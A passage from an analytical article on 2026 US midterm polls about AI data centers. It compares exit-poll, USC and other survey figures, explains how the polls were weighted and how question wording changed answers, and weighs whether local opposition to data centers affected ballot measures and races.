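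But that margin assumes random selection, and much of the Voter Poll's sample was not selected entirely at random. Verasight (2026) reports that it conducted 52,414 of the interviews, about 70% of the number SSRS planned before Election Day. Verasight recruits some of its panel at random and some through online advertising, and it doesn't give the proportions for this poll. SSRS acknowledges that statisticians have no agreed way to calculate a margin of error for such a mixture.

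USC's survey is much smaller than the exit poll, but its panel accepts only people whom staff selected at random. Both surveys miss people who dislike surveys, but they share no other obvious source of bias. The Penn survey is a less independent check on the exit poll because SSRS ran both.

### How weighting to the vote count works

SSRS relies more on political characteristics to weight the Voter Poll than USC's panel does to weight its surveys. In 2025, SSRS first adjusted the pre-election respondents to match each state's registered voters on characteristics including age, gender, race, education, party registration and 2024 vote. It adjusted the in-person interviews separately. When someone refuses an interview outside a polling place, the interviewer records their apparent age, sex and race, and SSRS uses those records to correct for groups that refused more often.

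SSRS then combines the two parts so that mail, early and Election Day voters each have the right share. In *modeling the 2025 electorate and weighting a multimode voter poll*, SSRS warns that the weights have to allow for people who misreport whether they plan to vote early or on Election Day.

In the last step, which is possible only in an exit poll, SSRS adjusts the weights after the votes are counted so that the respondents' votes match the actual result in each state. Suppose 55% of respondents in a state voted for the Democrat and 45% for the Republican, but the actual result was a tie. SSRS would multiply the weight of each Democratic voter by about 0.91 (50 ÷ 55) and that of each Republican voter by about 1.11 (50 ÷ 45).

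This correction would change the data center result only a little. If 87% of Democratic voters and 62% of Republican voters opposed a local data center, the share opposed would fall from 75.8% to 74.5%. Results published early on election night can therefore differ slightly from the final ones, which may be why AP's figure is less exact than the others.

Matching the vote count protects the Voter Poll against having too many supporters of one party, but it doesn't help if people who dislike data centers were more willing to take part than others who voted the same way. Verasight reports that its 2025 interviews came within 2.6 points of the result in every contest it covered. That is good evidence that its sample can measure votes, but there is no official count of opinions about data centers to test it against.

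### Who opposed a local data center?

Opposition was widespread and included 62% of Republicans. Majorities were opposed in urban, suburban and rural areas, according to Lundry's summary of the CBS results, and AP found majorities opposed in both red and blue states. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports "big majorities" in every state it considered a Senate battleground. More than half of voters called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

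Developers plan to build most new data centers in rural areas, while most existing ones are in cities. The rural result therefore shows that opposition is not limited to people who expect a data center nearby or already live near one. The geographical results resemble USC's, in which demand for AI regulation varied by only 7 points between regions.

The 76% is higher than the local opposition that most other polls found. CNBC's October poll found 63% opposed. Three weeks after the election, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* found 57% of voters opposed. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly.

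The exit poll could have found more opposition than CNBC's poll because its answer options were different. In CNBC's poll, 63% opposed a nearby data center, 13% supported one, and 24% did neither. If that 24% had been required to choose and had split evenly, opposition would have been 75%, close to the exit poll's 76%. The same calculation for Democrats, of whom 80% were opposed and 4% supportive, gives 88%, compared with 87% in the exit poll. The even split is an assumption, but the two polls could be measuring the same opinions if the exit poll offered only a choice between favoring and opposing. In that case, the 76% includes many people with no strong view.

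### The USC survey and the exit poll side by side

| | USC on AI | USC on data centers | Voter Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults | Adults | People who voted in the midterms |
| Date | October 2026 | October 2026 | October 22 to November 3, 2026 |
| Sample | 2,980 | 2,980 | About 80,000, perhaps half for this question |
| Opinion measured | Government does too little to regulate AI | Government does too little to regulate data centers | Opposed to a data center in own community |
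| Overall | 76% | 78% | 76% |
| Democrats | 86% | 88% | 87% |
| Independents | 72% | 73% | 78% |
| Republicans | 68% | 69% | 62% |
| Party gap | 18 points | 19 points | 25 points |

Midterm voters are older and more educated than the adult population. In ABC's table, 30% of voters were under 45, compared with a little under half of all adults. About 41% of adults had no education beyond high school in the 2016 census figures, compared with 23% of voters.

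These differences probably matter little for USC's main results. Older people were at most 5 points more likely than younger ones to say "too little," so an electorate this much older would raise the national figure by less than a point. Party makes little difference either. If Democrats, Republicans and independents who voted had the same views as those in USC's survey, 75% of voters would say the government does too little on AI and 77% would say the same about data centers. Nonvoters could still differ from voters in ways that age and party don't capture, and USC did not publish results for voters alone.

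The party gap is wider in the exit poll almost entirely because of Republicans. Democrats gave nearly the same answers to all three questions, while Republicans were 6 or 7 points less likely to oppose a local data center than to say the government regulates too little. This is somewhat surprising because Republicans are usually warier of regulation. Perhaps some of them think a data center would bring jobs and tax revenue to their town but still want the government to make sure the company pays for its power.

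Chance could also explain part of the difference between the gaps. USC's 19-point gap for data centers probably has a margin of error of about ±5 to ±7 points, depending on how many people it interviewed from each party, so the exit poll's 25-point gap is near the edge of that margin. The surveys also covered different groups of people, and voters may be more loyal to their party's positions than nonvoters.

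The position of independents differed even more between the two surveys. In USC's survey they were much closer to Republicans than to Democrats, but in the exit poll they were 9 points from Democrats and 16 from Republicans. The independents who voted leaned Democratic that year, backing Democratic House candidates by 56% to 39% in ABC's table. Their share of voters in that table also depends heavily on the definition, falling from 33% to 8% when people who lean toward a party are counted with it. Neither survey is good evidence that independents are naturally closer to one party on this issue.

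### Why the two 76% figures are a coincidence

USC's 76% for AI matches the exit poll's figure, but it measures what people think of the government's record on AI, while the exit poll measures how they feel about a data center in their community. USC's 78% for data centers is closer in topic, but it is also about the government's record.

The matching 76% figures don't show that the same people hold both views. If both figures applied to the same population, as few as 52% could hold both, with 24% holding only the first view and another 24% only the second.

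An electrician who builds data centers, for example, might welcome one in town but still want the government to test powerful AI models before companies release them. A parent worried about chatbots might say the government does too little on AI but have no objection to a data center two miles away. Both would count toward USC's 76% but not toward the exit poll's figure.

A farmer might oppose a data center next to the family's land but think the government already has plenty of rules and AI companies should be free to compete with China. That farmer would count toward the exit poll's 76% but not toward USC's figure.

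Some polls suggest these combinations are common. In July, Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* found that most voters didn't want a huge data center nearby, but that voters didn't want Congress to get involved either. This doesn't necessarily contradict USC's 78%, since people can want their state or county to act instead. But it shows that people can oppose a data center without wanting a federal law.

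Trump's MAGA supporters in CNBC's poll are another example. Nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% preferred a pause, as quoted by Political Wire. But only 29% would support a data center within 10 miles of their home, so at least about a quarter of them wanted AI development to continue but would not support a data center nearby.

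The best evidence that opposition to data centers and demand for AI regulation don't reflect a single underlying opinion comes from the Penn survey. Between spring and summer, local opposition to data centers grew much faster than demand for AI regulation, and the difference between the two shares shrank from 16 percentage points to 7.

Distance also affects answers to the exit poll question but not the USC question. Lundry describes a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. An exit poll that asked about data centers in the voter's state might have found much less than 76% opposition, and its result would not have seemed to match USC's.

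A University of Houston poll that Lundry cites also has a 76% figure, for the share of Texas voters who thought that a data center nearby would make their electricity more expensive. With so many polls about AI and data centers in one year, and most finding large majorities, some percentages are bound to be identical.

### What the exit poll supports

The exit poll strengthens the case that dissatisfaction with data centers is broad and includes most Republicans. USC found this among 2,980 members of its own panel, and SSRS found it in a far larger sample of voters, recruited and weighted differently. USC's weights don't account for politics, which was a reasonable concern, but Republicans also opposed local data centers by a wide margin in the exit poll, whose weights do account for it.

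The exit polls support the findings indirectly, because people can oppose a data center without wanting more regulation. Opponents will often need the government to stop a data center, through a zoning decision, a refused permit or a ban, which gives many of them a reason to say the government does too little. But some will think their local government is already doing enough, and the exit poll results don't show how many.

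The exit polls offer less support for USC's results on AI itself. The results that CBS News, Lundry and Reason describe concern local opposition to data centers and how much data centers influenced votes. They don't show whether voters thought the government was doing too little about AI models, chatbots or the companies that make them. SSRS may still have asked about this, because it put some questions to only half of its respondents and its questionnaire may have included other AI questions that drew less attention.

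Voters may have opposed data centers because they distrust Big Tech, as Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's emphasis would suggest, or because they expected higher bills and more noise. The 76% figure is compatible with either explanation. To test USC's finding that 71% do not trust big tech companies at all, exit pollsters would have to ask voters about the companies as well as the data centers.

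## Did these opinions decide votes?

Most Americans could want stricter rules for AI and data centers and still vote as they would have otherwise. An opinion's effect on an election depends partly on the issue's salience, meaning how much it matters to voters. Someone who opposes a nearby data center may care more about grocery prices, or may never have considered voting for the other party.

Voters also have to see a difference between the candidates, and in June many didn't. Climate Power's *GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (2026) reports that 46% trusted neither party on data centers or didn't know which to trust. The rest split almost evenly, with Democrats 2 points ahead.

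Even a clear difference between candidates might not have helped either side in the spring. In May, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters to choose between a candidate who would ban new data centers because of their energy and water use and one who would build them for the jobs and tax revenue. The candidate who would ban them got 41% and the one who would build them got 42%. However, 49% of the same voters favored a data center in their own community, far more than in most polls, and opinion became less favorable over the summer.

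### What voters said influenced them

In surveys from the end of the campaign, the share of voters influenced by data centers ranged from 3% to 57%. Lundry reports all the figures in the table except the one from NBC's October poll, which comes from Reason.

| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voter Poll, reported by NBC | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in the vote for Congress | 56% |
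| Voter Poll, reported by AP | AI data centers were "crucial" | About 1 in 4 |
| NBC poll, October | AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| TrueDot, October 29 | Data centers were the most important issue in the vote | 3% |
| TrueDot, direct question | Candidates' positions on data centers influenced the vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot, after a yes-or-no question | Candidates' positions on data centers influenced the vote | 33% |

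The first two rows are consistent. NBC's 56% combines the 23% who said "crucial" and the 33% who said "major," and AP's "about 1 in 4" is almost certainly the same 23%.

Data centers ranked below the other issues in NBC's results. Government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90% of voters, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74% and immigration enforcement for 73%, compared with 56% for data centers. On average, voters called almost four of the five issues crucial or major, so their answers are little evidence of what decided their votes.

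The issues differ more clearly in how many voters called them "crucial." Roughly half gave that rating to the cost of living and to corruption, about twice the share who gave it to data centers, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026). About four in ten said they were voting to oppose Trump.

The 3% figures probably understate the influence of data centers. People could name only one issue, and a voter who blames a data center for a higher electricity bill might well name the cost of living instead.

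A few percent of voters can also decide a close race. Democrat Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate race by about five points. Each voter who switches parties changes the margin by two votes, so Brown's whole lead could be accounted for if about 2.5% of voters switched to him. But there is no evidence that the people who named data centers switched parties, and many may already have been Democrats.

### The TrueDot experiment

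TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters nationwide and randomly split them into two halves. It asked the first half directly how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some."

TrueDot first asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked those who said yes how much. Lundry reports that 33% of everyone in the second half said data centers had influenced their vote.

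The 24-point gap is too large to be chance. With about 976 people in each half and a design effect of 2, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±6 points. The halves otherwise differed only by chance, so the way TrueDot asked must have caused most of the gap.

The likely reason is that asking "how much" implies there was some influence to report. A person who had hardly thought about data centers can say "some" to be agreeable, or because the issue seems like one a responsible voter would consider. The yes-or-no question makes it easier to say that the issue didn't matter.

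The 33% figure may not be the true one, because some people may say no just to finish the survey faster. Others may have cared a great deal about data centers but had two candidates with the same position, so "no" would be accurate for them. The true share is probably somewhere between the two results.

OpenAI, which develops data centers, paid for the survey and would benefit if politicians believed that opposing data centers wins few votes. A sponsor can influence which questions a pollster asks and which results are published, but it would be hard to produce a false gap between two random halves without falsifying data. The sponsor could more easily have affected the 3%, which depends on the list of 15 issues that TrueDot offered. However, NBC's poll also found 3%, and OpenAI had no known role in that poll.

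The Voter Poll's question, like TrueDot's direct version, was about how big a factor the issue was. If the direct wording inflated both results by the same proportion, NBC's 56% would fall to about 32% (56 × 33 ÷ 57). This is only a rough guide, because "major" is a stronger word than "some" and fewer people may have chosen it out of politeness. The same wording probably inflated the figures for other issues too, which makes the ranking more reliable than the percentages. Data centers ranked well behind corruption and the cost of living.

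Another TrueDot result suggests distrust similar to what USC found. When asked what affected their vote, 28% cited politicians not listening and 23% cited the data centers themselves.

### How people voted on data centers directly

Low salience matters much less on local ballot measures, because people vote on a single question and don't have to weigh it against a candidate's party or other policies. Lundry counted 47 local measures about data centers on the November 3 ballots in 10 states, and the side that wanted to restrict data centers won 46 of them. That side took 73% of roughly 260,000 votes, and its median share across the measures was about 77%.

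In February, the city council in Wilmington, Ohio, approved four rezonings covering about 546 acres for data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on all four. The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezonings.

Other sources give different totals. The election encyclopedia Ballotpedia counted 41 measures and found that restriction won in 40, according to Greenwood's *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026). Fortune counted 45, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026).

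The counts of 41 and 47 differ because Lundry's figures come from Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker that started with Ballotpedia's list and added measures from another national roundup, county election offices and local news. Both counts cover 10 states and include 21 measures in Ohio, which *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) confirms for the shorter count. The six extra measures must therefore be outside Ohio, and the side favoring restriction must have won all of them.

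The extra measures also seem to be ones in which "yes" meant restricting data centers. Ballotpedia lists 27 such measures that passed, which leaves 13 other wins. Lundry also counts 13 wins in which voters rejected a measure that would have allowed a data center, so the longer list has 33 approved restrictions, six more than Ballotpedia's. Some of those six are probably in Maine, where Lundry counts seven moratoriums or pauses and Greenwood's summary of Ballotpedia mentions three. Maine doesn't publish local results centrally, which makes its town votes easy to miss.

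The margin depended on what voters had to decide:

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether people want data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Rules on process, with no mention of data centers | 5 | 51% |
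| Conditions for data centers seeking a tax break | 1 | 87% |

Rules on process got the least support, although they are close to what many people mean by regulation. For example, voters in Grove City, Ohio, passed a requirement for a citywide vote on big developments with 55%, and voters in Sprigg Township, Ohio, adopted zoning with 53%. Someone who tells a pollster that the government does "too little" to regulate data centers won't necessarily vote for a new review procedure.

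However, five measures in small places are weak evidence for that. Rural voters may dislike zoning for reasons that have nothing to do with data centers. The measure with the highest percentage in the table, in Perry, Ohio, was also a rule rather than a ban. It required developers of very large data centers to post a bond before seeking a tax break.

The 73% isn't an estimate of national opinion either. Many of these measures reached the ballot because residents were already organizing against data centers, and 260,000 votes are well under 1% of a normal midterm turnout. *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) also exaggerates a little by calling all 47 measures moratoriums, since only seven were.

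### Why Harwood was different

Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a measure on large industrial projects by 325 to 105. It would have required the projects to undergo an independent technical review and at least one public hearing, and the city to justify its approval in writing. Headlines described Harwood as the one town that voted for data centers, but residents were not voting on whether to have one.

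Harwood's city council had already approved rezoning for an Applied Digital data center in September 2025, and the measure would not have affected that project. Mayor Blake Hankey objected that the measure's requirements would also apply to other businesses and would be a financial burden on a small city, Greenwood reports. A resident who disliked data centers could therefore still have had a reason to vote no.

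The measure's supporters, a group called Voices of Harwood, blame the campaign against them for its defeat. A coalition of residents and the regional chamber of commerce paid for mailers urging a no vote. Michael Swartz, a member of Voices of Harwood, also told the Minot Daily News, in *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026), that a rewrite of the ballot summary made the proposal sound more burdensome, and that a voter who read only the summary would probably have rejected the measure.

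Nobody can say how many votes the mailers or the summary changed, but the wording probably mattered. Lundry found that the vote for restriction averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used the words "data center" and 64% in the nine that didn't. Harwood, one of the nine, accounts for almost half of that 12-point difference, since the other eight average about 69%.

### The case that data centers helped Democrats

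Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, and several of their most surprising victories came in races where data centers were a prominent issue. In Ohio, Brown's ads called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio." According to Lundry, an August memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee called data centers an "anchor" around Husted's neck.

In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt approvals of new data centers. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, who won the state's Senate race, wanted to end data centers' sales tax exemption. Clayton Tucker became the first Democrat elected state agriculture commissioner since 1986 and said that promising to fight data centers was critical to winning. He told the AP that ranchers everywhere had worried about their water (ABC News, *Data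 centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, 2026).

These results fit the claim but can't show that data centers decided the races. Abbott had also turned against data centers over the summer, but lost. Winning candidates tend to credit the messages they chose. Ruddock, who welcomes the backlash, concedes that big campaigns rarely depend on one issue.

Newsweek had rated every member of Congress on a scale from AI skeptic to AI booster. Its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were boosters. Newsweek concludes that the members who most favored accelerating AI were the most likely to lose.

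That conclusion needs a comparison with the Republicans who won. If about 87% of them were boosters too, the ratings made no difference. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 out of 5 on support for data centers, compared with 1.97 for Democrats, so many boosters would have lost in a bad year for Republicans even if no voter had cared about AI.

In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst more cautiously suggest that Republicans' ties to an unpopular AI industry may have contributed to their losses. The researchers' August survey found that 52% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, which shows that some Republican voters disagreed with Trump, but not that any voted for a Democrat as a result.

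### The case against, and the replies

One reason to doubt that these opinions decided votes is that voters cared more about the economy. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported in October that it was the top issue for voters overall. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reported that about 8 in 10 registered voters that month said lowering the cost of living should be one of the next Congress's highest priorities, and roughly 7 in 10 said the same about ending the war in Iran. When TrueDot asked what Washington should prioritize in 2027, 38% chose the economy and 10% chose data centers.

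The counterargument is that data centers were part of the cost of living. In TrueDot's survey, the most common worry about them was higher electricity bills, at 23%, ahead of harms from AI at 15%. Lundry argues that data centers were the only pressure on household budgets that people could see and vote against.

That explains the ballot measures well. In the candidate races, it means electricity bills and data centers are hard to separate as issues. Democrats might have done just as well by running on electricity bills without mentioning data centers.

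Campaign ads provide a more direct objection. Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to an analysis on X that Reason cites. Before the election, campaign operatives from both parties told the New York Post that attacks on data centers were performing poorly with voters.

Reason replies that candidates in both parties had turned against data centers, so a Democrat could not stand out by attacking them. Some evidence supports this. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026) reported that politicians of both parties were already distancing themselves from data centers in August. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor pressed the Democrat, David Crowley, to take a harder line. Crowley had opposed a moratorium but came to support one, and won.

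A simpler explanation may be that campaigns spend most where they might lose, so Democrats who advertised heavily on any subject would tend to have narrower margins than those in safe seats. The advocacy group Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and governor's races with Democratic ads about AI or holding technology companies to account, and the group's *The AI Election* (2026) notes that these included some of the most competitive races. A fair test would compare candidates in equally difficult races.

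Tech Oversight also argues that so many campaigns would not have paid for these ads unless testing had shown they worked. According to AdImpact figures in ABC News, campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads mentioning data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one. But campaigns also copy each other, and what the operatives told the New York Post suggests that not all the tests were encouraging.

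On this evidence, data centers probably won Democrats some votes, but corruption, prices and Trump probably mattered more. The issue might have decided a few close races. Researchers could test this by comparing precincts near proposed data centers with similar precincts elsewhere to see whether the first group moved further toward the Democrats. Aronoff (2026), in the New Republic article *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, suggests looking at New Jersey's 2nd congressional district, where a Democrat won unexpectedly.

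### What officials have done since

By early December, the election had produced more plans than laws, partly because most of the winners had not taken office. ABC News reports that of the 34 winning candidates for governor in races AP had called by November 6, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions on data centers, and 12 of those supported bans or moratoriums. Crowley was considering requiring developers to disclose their water and energy use and to show community support before a project goes ahead. The Democratic governors of Virginia and New Jersey had announced frameworks for holding data centers more accountable.

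Democrats in Congress had several bills to build on. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed halting construction of new AI data centers. The GRID Savings Act would make data centers that need at least 150 megawatts pay the related grid costs, and the separate GRID Act would bar new ones that need at least 20 megawatts from connecting to the grid. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) quotes an analyst who expects another moratorium bill but is unsure how far it would get. Trump can veto any of these bills.

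Before the election, Senate Democrats blocked a weaker Republican bill, sponsored by Husted, that would have required states to consider standards for who pays data centers' electricity costs. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "toothless." A majority can want more regulation and still get no new law, at least for a while, if its representatives disagree about how strict the law should be.

Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it develops data centers and asked policymakers for "clear rules." The Data Center Coalition, an industry association, said it expected winning candidates to try to keep their promises on moratoriums, but warned that communities could lose tax revenue.

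In Texas, permit reviews had already resumed after Abbott's pause, and Hinojosa was not due to take office until January.
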